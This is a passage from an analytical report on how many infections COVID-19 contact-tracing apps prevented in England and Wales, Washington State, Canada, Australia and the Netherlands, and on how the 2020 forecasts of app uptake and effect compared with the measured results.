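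At 61% effectiveness, the warnings had the same effect as perfectly quarantining about 62,000 infected people. Each of those quarantines would have to prevent about 4.6 infections for the total to reach 284,000 prevented infections. One person seldom infects that many others directly, so most of the total are later infections, in people the recipient of the warning never met.

By December, the average warning arrived early enough that about 90% of an infected recipient's transmission would normally still be ahead.

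### Comparing neighbouring districts

The other method uses case numbers, rather than warnings, from the 338 local authority districts of England and Wales. In the middle half of these districts, uptake ranged from 24% to 32%. Wymant and colleagues compared each district only with neighbouring districts that had had similar case numbers before the launch. They also adjusted for poverty, local economic output and how rural each district was. After this matching, uptake no longer predicted case numbers before the launch, which suggests the method had removed at least some of the misleading differences between districts.

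They found that each extra percentage point of uptake went with about 2.3% fewer cases. The effect compounds, so in their formula a district with *p* more points of uptake has its expected cases multiplied by

e^(−0.023 × p)

Ten extra points of uptake would mean about 21% fewer cases. To get a national total, the researchers calculated how many cases each district would have had with 15% uptake, because they assumed that uptake below 15% brings negligible benefit. Applying the formula down to zero uptake instead would raise the estimate of averted cases from 594,000 to about 1.7 million, which is hard to believe when 1.9 million cases occurred. The district data contain little evidence about very low uptake, so the national total is less certain than the 2.3% estimate.

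The table gives the results of both methods. Brackets show the range across plausible assumptions for the first column of results and the 95% confidence interval for the second.

| | Multiplying from warnings | Comparing matched districts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases averted | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) |
| Deaths averted | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
| Share of cases averted | 13% | 24% |
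| Fewer cases per extra point of uptake | 0.8% (0.4–1.1%) | 2.3% (1.5–3.0%) |
| The same, before the update of 29 October | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| The same, after the update | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Wymant and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. People in districts with more app users may also have worn masks more or kept their distance better, in ways the matching missed, which would make the higher figure too high. Or people may have kept further from others because they knew the app was recording them, which would make the lower figure too low, since it counts only the effect of warnings. They think the true figure probably lies between the two.

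The update of 29 October corrected the app's launch settings, after which each infected user set off 2.9 times as many warnings. In the comparison of districts, the effect of uptake rose 2.4-fold. (The other method's effect also rose, but only because it multiplies by the number of warnings.) A software setting would not have changed how cautious app users were, so the rise in the district comparison is some evidence that the warnings themselves prevented infections. The evidence is weak because the estimate for the weeks before the update could be almost anything from zero to 2.1% per percentage point of uptake, and because a national lockdown and the Alpha variant both followed within two months.

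One supplementary analysis, which compared districts within groups of similar English areas, gives reason for caution. For the period before the update, it found about 1% *more* cases per extra percentage point of uptake, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The app can hardly have caused infections, so something else about those districts was affecting the result. Over the whole period, the same analysis found 2.8% fewer cases per point, and two others found 3.7% and 4.4% fewer. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size depends heavily on which districts one compares.

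The researchers also used the multiplication method to estimate which improvement would have helped most in November and December. Raising uptake by 20 percentage points everywhere would have cut cases by a further 24%. Raising adherence by 20 points, or sharing results automatically unless users objected, would each have cut them by about 7%, and getting test results a day sooner by under 4%. The figure for faster results includes only cases prevented through the app's warnings, and prompt testing also helps in other ways.

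### A million infections in a year

By 24 September 2021, users had reported about 2.1 million positive tests through the NHS COVID-19 app, which triggered 7.0 million warnings to other users. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that these warnings averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000).

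These figures come from the multiplication method alone. The researchers could not repeat the comparison of districts for the whole year, because people travelled more once restrictions eased and immunity from vaccines and earlier infections varied from place to place, so they lacked the check that had suggested a higher total in 2020.

Most of the range comes from the assumption about how far people cut their risky contacts after a warning. The central estimate is a 60% reduction (range 38% to 82%) until mid-May 2021 and 40% (range 20% to 60%) afterwards. The lower figure allows for changing public opinion and policy. From August, the app told fully vaccinated users to take a test instead of staying at home. The researchers had little data on any of this, so the range in the results shows how much the answer changes with their judgement, not statistical error.

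In other respects they were cautious. They credited the app only for the time between the warning and the moment when the recipient learned of the danger in some other way, such as from a friend's phone call or the first symptoms. They counted as infected only those recipients who reported a positive test, although the Office for National Statistics estimated that true infections were 1.5 to 3 times as numerous as recorded cases. In their data, between 40% and 55% of users who tested positive agreed to warn their contacts, a lower rate than the 72% that Wymant and colleagues had found.

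The number of deaths averted depends on when the infections would have happened. The study assumed that 1.9% of people with recorded cases died in the Alpha wave, in the winter of 2020 to 2021, but only 0.2% in the Delta wave that followed. Preventing a case in January therefore saved nearly ten times as many lives, on average, as preventing one in July, when the app was sending the most warnings. The calculation also assumes that the people spared infection were as vulnerable as the population of England. That is doubtful for app users, but more reasonable for people several infections down the chain of transmission.

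### Washington State, factor by factor

Elder and colleagues adapted the same method to study Washington State's system from March 2021 to February 2022. They estimated that it averted 64,000 cases (35,000 to 92,000), about 5% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. They reported the average value of each factor in the periods dominated by the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants, so readers can follow the whole calculation. The rows in italics are products of the rows above them.

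| | Alpha, March to June 2021 | Delta, July to November 2021 | Omicron, December 2021 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 28,000 | 162,000 | 899,000 |
| Recipients who were infected | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Share who quarantined | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Share of direct infections that quarantine prevented | 40% | 32% | 53% |
| *Direct infections averted* | *230* | *460* | *5,900* |
| Average size of the chain that each would have started | 11 | 27 | 7 |
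| *All cases averted* | *2,600* | *12,500* | *41,000* |

The products add up to about 56,000. The published total is somewhat higher because Elder and colleagues multiplied day by day instead of using averages. In this rough version, only about 6,600 of the averted cases (12%) are direct infections, and the rest are cases that would have followed later.

The published range again reflects uncertainty about adherence. The 56% comes from a survey that users could reach by opening their warning, and it counts anyone who reported staying home for the recommended time or until a test result arrived. Elder and colleagues give several reasons this may be too high, including that some people would have stayed home anyway because they felt ill. It could also be too low, because people who skipped a concert or wore a mask counted as doing nothing. They therefore tried 30% and 80%. Changing only this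 figure turns 64,000 into about 34,000 and 91,000, which is almost exactly the published range, so the range includes hardly any uncertainty about the later cases.

An earlier evaluation of Washington's system, cited in Sun and colleagues' comparison of countries, estimated that 34,500 warnings had averted about 8,500 cases up to April 2021, or one case for every four warnings. The Alpha column above, which uses better data that became available later, gives one case for every 11 warnings. The periods only partly overlap, so changes in the epidemic may explain some of the difference, but a forecaster who relied on the earlier figure would have expected each warning to avert far too many cases.

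### Canada's borrowed numbers

About 17% of Canada's population downloaded its app, COVID Alert, and about 8% were using it in March 2021. Sun and colleagues estimated that from March to July 2021 the app averted 6,284 to 10,894 infections and 57 to 101 deaths in the six provinces that sent the most warnings. The averted infections equaled 1.6% to 2.9% of those recorded there.

The app collected too little data to show how many recipients were infected, how early the warnings came or how many people stayed at home. Sun and colleagues took these values from the evaluations in Britain and Washington. They assumed, for example, that 5% to 6% of recipients were infected, as in England and Wales in late 2020. Elder and colleagues later found 3.7% for Washington in nearly the same months. With that value, Canada's range would fall to roughly 4,700 to 6,700.

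The most striking Canadian result is from Newfoundland and Labrador, where 23% of people used the app and it averted an estimated 172 to 298 infections, equal to 39% to 68% of the 439 cases recorded. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the app works well when enough people use it. But the province had only 564 warnings. On their assumptions, about 30 recipients were infected, and quarantine directly prevented the equivalent of 6 to 11 infections. The estimate is so much higher only because they assumed that each of these infections would have led to about 27 cases, compared with about 7 in Ontario. High uptake did produce more warnings per case in Newfoundland, but the longer assumed chains of infection account for a large part of the result. A small province might also have stopped such chains without the app.

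*Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System* estimates the system's impact by applying the British finding of 0.79% fewer cases per percentage point of uptake to California's adoption figures. The result depends on the British estimate, so it cannot confirm that estimate. Of the positive estimates here, only the comparison of English and Welsh districts tests the effect on infections without assuming how people behave after receiving a notification.

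### Prevented, postponed or traded for a lockdown

Most of the averted cases are later links in a chain of infection, so the strongest objections concern whether those people would have been infected anyway. Some would have caught the virus from someone else. The method mostly ignores this, and Elder and colleagues acknowledge that it probably makes their total too high. The problem is worst in the Omicron wave, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the rough Washington total. So many people were infected in those three months that someone who avoided one infected colleague often met another a week later. British reviewers raised the same concern in April 2020, when they suspected that an app might only postpone infections.

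Delaying infections could still save lives. Someone who avoided the virus in December 2020 and caught it the following August would probably have been vaccinated in between, and a much smaller share of recorded cases in the later wave were fatal. The first-year study also restarts its chains of transmission with each wave, so its count for an infection averted in the autumn leaves out any cases that infection might have led to the following summer.

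If the app had not existed and cases had risen faster, governments would also have reacted. Ministers might have imposed restrictions sooner or kept them longer, which would have prevented many of the extra million cases. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* states that its calculation holds all other measures fixed. The app may still have helped, with part of its benefit being fewer weeks of lockdown instead of fewer infections, but nobody has measured how much.

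The researchers also had an interest in the result. Several had designed the app or forecast its effects, the app's lead scientist co-wrote the 2021 paper, and the health department that ran the app paid for some of the work. The researchers disclosed all this in the 2021 paper and stated that the funders played no role in the analysis. The paper was peer reviewed at *Nature*. Its code is public, but the health department controlled access to the detailed data, so outsiders could check the reasoning more easily than the numbers.

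The main figures leave out some effects that would raise them. In July 2021, very large numbers of warnings went out in England just before cases fell steeply, and some epidemiologists have suggested a connection. People may also have avoided crowds to escape a warning, or booked a test sooner because the app made it easy. Without a way to measure these effects, it is reasonable to treat the estimate of 1 million as uncertain in both directions and less precise than its published range suggests.

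### COVIDSafe's 17 contacts

Australia launched COVIDSafe on 26 April 2020. According to *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, when an infected user agreed, the app passed its record of contacts to human tracers, who then called those people. Because tracers could see the contacts' details, researchers could check the app's list against the tracers' own, which was impossible with most Google-Apple apps.

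Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2022) studied all 619 people over the age of 12 with recorded COVID cases in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, between May and November 2020, and summarised their results in *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers*. Of these people, 137 (22%) used the app, although surveys had put use in the general population at 44%. The app detected 205 contacts, of whom 79 (39%) met the definition of a close contact, according to *What did the 10m COVIDSafe app actually achieve*, a report by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing.

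*Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, a survey of research on contact-tracing apps in the Western Pacific, reports that human tracers had already found all but 17 of those 79. The 17 made up 0.07% of all close contacts recorded in the period. The app detected 15% of the close contacts it should have found, and tracers had to spend time separating these from its other detections. The evaluators concluded that COVIDSafe was "not sufficiently effective to make a meaningful contribution" in the state, and found that it had not prevented any public exposures.

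COVIDSafe may have had a low detection rate partly because it missed iPhones. It did not use the Google-Apple system, and neither did the abandoned British app, which missed most iPhones in tests.

The tracers' thoroughness probably matters just as much. If 17 contacts were 0.07% of the total, tracers in New South Wales recorded about 24,000 close contacts, or roughly 40 per infected person. In England and Wales in late 2020, human tracers reached 1.8 contacts per infected person, and the app reached 4.4 per user who agreed to share a result. The definitions of a contact differ, but not enough to explain this gap. New South Wales averaged three or four cases a day, so its tracers had time to find nearly everyone. The English tracers faced thousands a day, so an app that added contacts automatically could contribute much more. Both evaluations can therefore be right about their own countries.

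A small study in Singapore found an even worse result for the app there. Eighteen hospital doctors carried both TraceTogether and a wearable tracking tag for ten days in May 2020, and researchers checked the contacts against medical records. The tag detected 97% of the contacts and TraceTogether detected none. A busy hospital is a difficult place for Bluetooth, and 18 people are too few to judge a national app, but the study shows that an app could fail at detecting contacts, before any warning was due.

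Switzerland's results lie somewhere in between. *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* summarises a Zurich study in which the SwissCovid app told 5% as many people to quarantine as human tracers did. Of those the app reached, 17% tested positive, nearly three times the share in England. The app apparently found people at high risk, but not many of them. The study does not estimate how many infections the app prevented, and it had not yet been peer reviewed.

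### What a prevented infection cost

COVIDSafe is the clearest case of money spent for little return. It cost $10 million, according to the headline of the ACS report. That is almost $600,000 for each of the 17 contacts that tracers in New South Wales would otherwise have missed. This figure is too high, because the money paid for a national app over its whole life and the evaluation covered one state for six months. The cost per infection prevented can't be calculated, because the evaluators did not find any infections that the app had prevented.

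The NHS app's development costs were spread over many more averted cases. Each £10 million spent comes to £10 per case averted if the app averted 1 million cases, and £22 if it averted 450,000. The larger burden probably fell on uninfected people who stayed at home after a warning. The number of warnings sent per case averted roughly indicates the size of that burden.

| Place and period | Warnings | Cases averted | Warnings per case averted |
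|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, September to December 2020 | 1.7 million | 284,000 | 6 |
| England and Wales, September 2020 to September 2021 | 7.0 million | 1 million | 7 |
| Six Canadian provinces, March to July 2021 | 70,000 | 6,284–10,894 | 6–11 |
| Washington State, March 2021 to February 2022 | 1.1 million | 64,000 | 17 |

If the average warning cost its recipient and their employer £100 in lost work (an invented figure), each case averted in England and Wales cost about £700 in quarantine and each death averted about £73,000. Many governments would pay that to save a life. But according to the first-year study, its limitations make the results hard to use in cost-benefit analysis, above all because it holds lockdowns fixed. The table therefore omits the value of shortening a lockdown, though one week less could be worth more than everything else in the calculation.

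### What the reviews concluded

Reviews of the evidence found few results they could combine. *Digital contact tracing in Aotearoa New Zealand* cites a scoping review (one that maps existing studies without pooling their results). In that review, 60% of studies found digital contact tracing effective "either epidemiologically, technically or with end-users". That test is generous, because an app could pass if its Bluetooth worked or its users liked it, even if it prevented no infections. The 60% figure also counts each study equally, whether it followed 18 doctors or 16.5 million app users.

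The Western Pacific review found only two studies that checked whether apps identified the right people, the Singapore and New South Wales studies. Both had unfavourable results, and neither tested the Google-Apple system. *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19*, which considered that system, found some early signs that it worked but described its effectiveness as still unclear.

Sun and colleagues had hoped to rank countries by the effect of their apps but judged the comparison inconclusive. Their table includes a Dutch estimate of about 45,000 cases and 271 deaths averted, equal to 2.4% of cases, beside British figures of 5% to 10%. They calculated these shares from each country's total cases up to July 2021, while the estimates of cases averted cover different and shorter periods, so the gap between the Dutch and British percentages reflects the periods covered as well as how well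 the apps worked. Wymant and colleagues' own figures of 13% and 24% are higher partly because they use only cases from the months they studied.

### The official verdicts

Two British institutions outside the health service have since reviewed the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body concerned with data and AI, reviewed the evidence on contact-tracing apps and digital vaccine passports in *Answers in the App Store?* (2023). It asked about effectiveness, public legitimacy, inequalities and governance. Preventing infections is evidence only of effectiveness. The NHS app could have averted a million cases and still have served poorer and minority groups badly, as its uptake figures suggest. The institute also intends the lessons to guide decisions about using AI in public health and social care.

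The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) on 19 November 2026. The report covers all four nations of the United Kingdom from January 2020 to 28 June 2022, and the app is one part of the much larger system it examines. Hits Radio reports that the apps were hard to access, particularly for digitally excluded groups, and that the inquiry makes nine recommendations, including better data collection.

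Directors of public health in local government, who had to work with the system, welcomed the last point. Their association agreed with the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, that data collection and evaluation fell short, and added that poor access to real-time data made it very hard to monitor the local effects of interventions (ADPH, 2026). Neither the association nor Hits Radio mentions an estimate of how many infections the app prevented.

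Governments could evaluate apps better without collecting more data about each user. Wymant and colleagues worked from counts of users and cases in each district, but they had no reason to believe that uptake differed by chance. A government that released its next app to districts in random order, a few weeks apart, could draw far more confident conclusions from the same kind of counts. It could also vary the threshold for a warning at random between districts; the NHS app's October update provided a similar test by accident.

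## How accurate the 2020 forecasts were

Roughly speaking, far fewer people in England and Wales and in Washington State used the apps than surveys had predicted, but the effect of a given level of use was fairly close to what epidemic models had predicted. This description fits the Netherlands less well, and it leaves out one of the boldest forecasts that the Oxford group made in spring 2020.

### One rule for every forecaster

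The simplest score is the result divided by the forecast. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0.5 means the forecaster expected twice what happened. Modellers stated what would happen at a given uptake, so the fair test is their forecast for the uptake that people reached. Their assumptions about detection, speed and adherence count as part of the forecast, because otherwise a modeller could excuse any miss by blaming an assumption that failed.

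Three of the results need some arithmetic:

- **Washington State.** Elder and colleagues estimated 64,000 averted cases against 1,105,000 recorded ones, so the system averted about 5.5% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. It had 1.1 million daily users over the year, or 14% of a population of about 7.7 million.
- **The Netherlands.** According to RIVM's *The CoronaMelder app* (2021), an evaluation by the national public health institute, 16% of the population used the app between December 2020 and March 2021, and it lowered R by 0.3%. If R was near 1 and each round of infections took five days, that compounds to about 4% fewer infections over the four months.
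- **England and Wales.** Wymant and colleagues compared their results with an earlier run of the Oxford model, in which 30% uptake averted about one infection for every four that still occurred. That is one in five, or 20%.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Result | Ratio | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiertz and colleagues | Uptake, United Kingdom | 51% | 29% of people aged 16 and over, active users, England and Wales, December 2020 | 0.57 | Good |
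| Jonker and colleagues | Uptake, Dutch people aged 15 and over | 64% | 16% of everyone, users, winter 2020–21 | 0.25 | Fair: result includes children |
| Buder and colleagues | Uptake, German internet users | 53% | 21% of everyone, downloads, October 2020 | 0.40 | Fair: different populations |
| Blom and colleagues | Uptake, Germans aged 18 to 77 | 35% | 21% of everyone, downloads, October 2020 | 0.60 | Fair: different populations |
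| Altmann and colleagues | Willingness to install, Italy | At least 68% | 15% of everyone, downloads, October 2020 | At most 0.22 | Fair: different populations |
| Altmann and colleagues | Willingness to install, France | At least 68% | 4% of everyone, downloads, October 2020 | At most 0.06 | Fair: different populations |
| Dutch government | Uptake target | 60% | 16% of everyone, users, winter 2020–21 | 0.27 | Poor: a target |
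| Abueg and colleagues | Fewer infections at 15% uptake, Washington | 8% | 5.5% at 14% uptake | 0.7 | Fair: same state, later year |
| The same model | Fewer infections at 30% uptake | 20% | 13% or 24% at 28% uptake, England and Wales | 0.65 or 1.2 | Fair: different country |
| Abueg and colleagues | Fewer infections at 15% uptake | 8% | About 4% at 16% uptake, Netherlands | 0.5 | Poor: different country, shorter period |
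| Oxford group, April 2020 | Infections averted per user | 0.5 to 1 | About 0.07, England and Wales, first year | 0.07 to 0.14 | Poor: restrictions returned |
| Hinch and colleagues | Epidemic suppressed at 56% uptake | Yes | 28% uptake in England and Wales | None | Untested |
| Ackland and Ackland | Chance that a warned person is infected | 5% | 6%, England and Wales, late 2020 | 1.2 | Fair: forecast for warnings based on symptoms |
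| Schneier | Value of the apps | None | 13% or 24% fewer infections, England and Wales | Undefined | Poor: no unit given |

All the uptake ratios are below 1. Without the Dutch target, they range from 0.06 to 0.60, with a median of about a third.

### How far the uptake ratio depends on what one counts

The ratio of 0.57 for the NHS app is the 29% of over-16s who were active users in late December 2020 divided by the forecast of 51.1%. It's the fairest single figure because the survey and the result cover similar populations and the date is soon after launch. Other defensible choices give ratios from 0.43 to 1.10.

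| What was counted | Uptake | Ratio to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **England and Wales (forecast 51.1%)** | | |
| Downloads, smartphone owners aged 16 and over, December 2020 | 56% | 1.10 |
| Active users, people aged 16 and over, December 2020 | 29% | 0.57 |
| Active users, everyone, December 2020 | 23% | 0.45 |
| Active users, people aged 16 and over, July 2021 | 38% | 0.74 |
| Phones with tracing on, people aged 16 and over, September 2021 | 22% | 0.43 |
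| **Netherlands (forecast 64.1%)** | | |
| Downloads, everyone, November 2020 | 22.5% | 0.35 |
| Downloads, everyone, May 2021 | Almost 30% | 0.47 |
| Active users, everyone, May 2021 | 18% | 0.28 |
| Users, everyone, December 2020 to March 2021 | 16% | 0.25 |

The British download figures come from Dowthwaite and colleagues, and the other British figures come from *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. The two Dutch figures for May 2021 come from Ter Haar, Bosdriesz and colleagues (2023), *The epidemiological impact of digital and manual contact tracing*. The November figure comes from Siffels and Sharon (2024), *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*.

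The July 2021 ratio of 0.74 makes the British forecast look more accurate than it was. The survey had asked about contact tracing, but by then many people had installed the app to check in at pubs. The 1.10 figure overstates the forecast's accuracy even more, because it counts downloads and leaves out everyone without a smartphone.

Britain's ratio also depends on which app design's forecast is used. It would be 0.39 with the 73.5% forecast for the app that Wiertz and colleagues recommended. The released app had only one of that version's two main attractions, so the fairest ratio is probably between 0.39 and 0.57.

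In the Netherlands, the app's design made almost no difference to the ratio of actual to forecast use. The forecasts for the least and most attractive apps were 59.3% and 65.7%, which give ratios of 0.27 and 0.24. If people aged 15 and over make up 85% of the population and account for all the users, restricting the result to them raises actual use from 16% to 19% and the ratio for the most attractive app to 0.29. The wording of the question mattered more. Only 43.1% of the same respondents agreed that they would use an app, which gives a ratio of 0.37.

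The ratios for Germany, Italy and France probably overstate use, because they are based on downloads. The Dutch health ministry, VWS, estimated that about 60% of CoronaMelder downloads were in active use, the highest share among six European countries with known figures.

### Effect per point of uptake

Abueg and colleagues forecast 8% fewer infections at 15% uptake, or about 0.5% fewer per percentage point of uptake. Wymant and colleagues measured a reduction of 0.8% per point with one method and 2.3% with the other. At face value, the British app's effect per point was between one and a half and four times the forecast.

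However, these figures measure different things. The 0.5% is the average benefit per point over the first 15 points of uptake. The 0.8% and 2.3% are the benefit of one more point in places where about a quarter of people already used the app. An additional user adds more benefit there because she can exchange warnings with more people.

The Oxford model's forecast reduction rises from 8% at 15% uptake to 20% at 30% uptake, which is 0.8% for each extra percentage point of uptake. This figure is approximate because the two runs covered slightly different lengths of time. It agrees with the estimate based on warnings and is about a third of the estimate from comparing districts.

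Averages are available for more places:

| Place | Uptake | Fewer infections | Average per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, Washington | 15% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Forecast, same model | 30% | 20% | 0.7% |
| England and Wales, from warnings | 28% | 13% | 0.5% |
| England and Wales, from districts | 28% | 24% | 0.9% |
| Washington State | 14% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Netherlands | 16% | About 4% | 0.2% |
| Six Canadian provinces | 8% | 1.6–2.8% | 0.2–0.4% |

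On this measure, only the comparison of English and Welsh districts exceeds the forecast. The other results are about a third to nine tenths of it, depending on which forecast one uses. The Canadian row deserves little weight because Sun and colleagues borrowed most of their assumptions from Britain and Washington. California can't be added because *Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System* uses the British figure per point.

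### Did the conditional forecasts hold?

Washington is the closest test, because the state's average uptake was within one percentage point of the 15% scenario. Elder and colleagues estimated that the app averted 35,000 to 92,000 cases, a reduction of 3% to 8%, so the forecast of 8% is at the top of their range.

Even this comparison favors the forecast. About 60% of the year's recorded cases came in the Omicron wave, when 1.74 million people, or 23% of the state, were using the system. The model would imply a reduction of about 14% at that uptake, but the system averted about 6% of cases, a ratio of 0.4. But the wave lasted only three months, so the benefit had less time to compound than in the forecast, which covered five and a half months. A ratio between 0.4 and 0.7 seems reasonable for Washington.

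The Dutch result is weaker, and a forecast made specifically for that country was even less accurate. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* summarises Kretzschmar and colleagues' model, based on Dutch data, in which an app with 20% adoption was more effective than manual tracing. CoronaMelder came close to that adoption but was much less effective. Testing, manual tracing and the app together lowered R by 12.7%, and RIVM attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to the app. Ter Haar and colleagues found that people in Amsterdam gave an app warning as a reason for 1.5% of tests and a call from a tracer for 5.0%.

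Delays explain part of this failure. Before November 2021, a Dutch user who tested positive could not send warnings until a health worker had entered a date. People who took a test after an app warning did so four to five days after the contact, about the same as people whom a tracer had called. Kretzschmar and colleagues had studied the effect of delays, and the Dutch app was not the one they had modelled. But a government deciding in 2020 whether to build an app needed to know how fast the real one would be.

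The least accurate forecast was the Oxford group's in April 2020, that an app would prevent one infection for every one or two users. In its first year, the NHS app prevented about one infection for every 14 users, partly because governments restricted contact whenever infections rose. The September forecast for Washington was more accurate, perhaps because the modellers had fitted their model to an epidemic that restrictions were already slowing.

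Forecasts of the uptake needed to control the epidemic were no more useful, because they disagreed so much. The same review lists estimates of 90% to 95% if people stopped distancing, 56% from Hinch and colleagues, 40% from Kretzschmar and colleagues, and 30% if the virus was spreading at a moderate rate. Uptake in England and Wales came within two percentage points of 30%, and they still went into lockdown in November 2020. The 30% estimate could still be right, since infections may have been spreading faster than "moderate", but a government can't do much with a threshold if it doesn't know which conditions it will face.

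#### Partly right for the wrong reasons

The British result is puzzling. The same model's forecast for Washington implied that 72% of risky encounters between users would lead to a quarantine, but rates from several countries suggest about 15%. If the model was that wrong about the steps after installation, the app's total effect in England and Wales should have fallen far short of the forecast, yet it was 0.65 or 1.2 times what was forecast.

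Allowing for clustering closes some of the gap. With Swiss levels of clustering, a perfect app's effect on R is about 1.5 times as large as under random mixing, which would raise the calculated figure from 0.2 to about 0.3. Wymant and colleagues also assumed that quarantine was 61% effective, while the rough calculation used 40% compliance. Using 61% raises the figure to nearly 0.5. The rest of the gap could come from error in any of these figures, or from a real benefit that the calculation misses, such as people taking more care because they had the app.

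So the total was about right, even though the forecast for at least one important part, adherence, was too high. Errors that cancel out in one country may not cancel out in another, and they apparently didn't in the Netherlands.

#### Who did the measuring

Four of the 13 people who wrote the 2021 evaluation of the NHS app (Robert Hinch, Lucie Abeler-Dörner, David Bonsall and Christophe Fraser) had also co-written the Washington forecast. *New research shows tracing apps can save lives*, the University of Oxford's press release for that forecast, describes Fraser and Bonsall as scientific advisers to the government's Test and Trace programme, which developed the app.

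There is no sign that this overlap distorted the results. A greater problem is that the forecast and the estimate from warnings use a similar method. Both multiply contacts by an assumed adherence rate and then add later infections, so their agreement partly reflects that method. The comparison of districts avoids this problem and gave a higher figure, but differences between the districts' residents may have inflated it.

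Studies less connected to the Oxford group found weaker results. Elder and colleagues adapted the group's method and found a smaller average effect per point, and RIVM found an even smaller one. But uptake in Washington and the Netherlands was also about half of Britain's, which should lower the average benefit per point. Three places are too few to tell whether the difference comes from uptake or from who did the study.

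#### Which error mattered more

Nobody seems to have published a forecast that combined the survey with the model, but combining them gives an estimate of what a British official would have predicted in spring 2020. The model predicted that infections would fall by about 20% at 30% uptake and roughly 70% at 75% uptake, so the survey's 51% uptake would give a reduction of about 43%. At the 28% uptake that Britain reached, the model gives about 19%. The measured reduction was 13% or 24%.

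The uptake error alone took the forecast from 43% to 19%, and everything else moved it by about five points up or down. For England and Wales, this suggests that the conditional forecast was about right and the uptake forecast was wrong. In the Netherlands, both were wrong. The survey was off by a factor of four, and the Oxford model by a further factor of about two.

### The verdict on each group

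The forecasts that could be tested at their assumed uptake were usually correct to within a factor of about two, and they mostly erred on the high side. The April forecast of infections averted per user is the clear exception. Ter Haar and colleagues cite one group of modellers from the pandemic's first year that used less optimistic values and expected an impact in the single digits. That forecast fits Washington and the Netherlands well but is too low for England and Wales.

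**Survey researchers** overestimated uptake in every country in the table, typically by a factor of two to four and in France by far more. They had some basis for confidence. Jonker and colleagues cited studies of flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening in which choice experiments correctly predicted over 90% of people's decisions. They also noted that those decisions raise fewer privacy concerns, and that their own figure was for potential uptake, with no date attached. Wiertz and colleagues also gave warnings, as did Buder and colleagues, but none of them estimated how large the error was likely to be.

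Blom and colleagues, who asked about an app that already existed, did best among the German forecasters.

**Governments** mostly set targets. The Dutch one is the easiest to score, and its ratio of 0.27 is about as bad as the Dutch survey's. According to Siffels and Sharon, the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, first said the country had to try to reach 60%, when the app was meant to relieve overworked contact tracers. By September 2020 he declined to name any figure in advance. In November, when 22.5% of the population had downloaded the app, he judged it by the share of people it warned who had not yet heard from a tracer, which was 99.8%. Reaching people before tracers do is a real advantage, but that percentage doesn't show how many people the app warned.

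Sceptics forecast uptake more accurately than effect. Ackland and Ackland doubted that uptake would come close to the 75% they thought necessary, and they were right about Britain. Their estimate that a warned person had a 5% chance of being infected is also among the most accurate numbers in the table.

Schneier's forecast of "absolutely no value" can't be scored as a ratio, because that would mean dividing by zero, but its error can be measured in percentage points. If he meant no reduction in infections, he missed the British result by 13 or 24 points, while the Oxford model missed by 7 or 4. In Washington he missed by 5.5 points and the model by 2.5. In the Netherlands, his zero and the model's 8% were about equally far from the result. In New South Wales, where evaluators found no meaningful contribution, zero was about right. A forecast of no effect was wrong as a general claim, but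 for a country with low uptake it wasn't much worse than the model.

In *Tracing the next pandemic*, University of Sydney researchers Riemer and Peter attribute the difference to infection levels. They argue that an app finds few contacts when infections are rare, as they were in Australia, and is useful when the virus is widespread, as in Britain. Blanket forecasts of success or failure did not allow for this.

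Milder sceptics are harder to fault. Soltani, Calo and Bergstrom expected help "on the margins", which describes a 4% or 5.5% reduction well but a 24% reduction poorly. Anderson's "not much use" is similarly vague, since neither forecast included a number. Jason Bay was right that no app was ready to replace human tracers. *The Economist*'s May 2020 headline "Don't rely on contact tracing apps", cited in a Cass Business School briefing, was sound advice but not a measurable prediction.

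### What the record is too thin to show

Very few of these forecasters said how likely they thought their figures were. Abueg and colleagues gave ranges for each county, but these cover only how much the simulation's results varied, not the chance that its assumptions were wrong. So nobody can check whether the forecasts were calibrated in the strict sense.

There are also fewer separate forecasts than the table suggests. Surveys overestimated uptake in all five European countries. If each had been equally likely to be too high or too low, and all were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. But they were far from independent:

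- Buder and colleagues largely repeated the British survey in Germany, and all four of its authors worked on both.
- Altmann and colleagues supplied the forecasts for both France and Italy from a single questionnaire.
- Most of the apps used the same Google-Apple software, so a weakness in it would have affected several countries at once.

If the five amount to only two independent cases, the chance is 1 in 4. The number of countries therefore adds less support than it seems to. The direction of the error is still believable, because there are good reasons to expect fewer people to install the apps than say they will.

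The 60% figure spread in the same way. Wiertz et al. and Buder et al. both attribute it to the Oxford group, and the Dutch government took its target from modelling studies. These three mentions of 60%, in three countries, are closer to one forecast than to three. Some were also meant to persuade. A minister who announces a 60% target wants people to install the app and may privately expect much lower uptake, so a missed target is weak evidence of bad forecasting.

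Policies changed while the apps were running. In the Netherlands, contacts without symptoms could not get a free test until December 2020, two months after the app launched. People in Britain gained a new reason to install the app when venues reopened. Health authorities also changed which contacts counted as risky, and *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* notes that these rules differed between countries and periods. A single ratio for an app therefore averages over periods when different policies applied.

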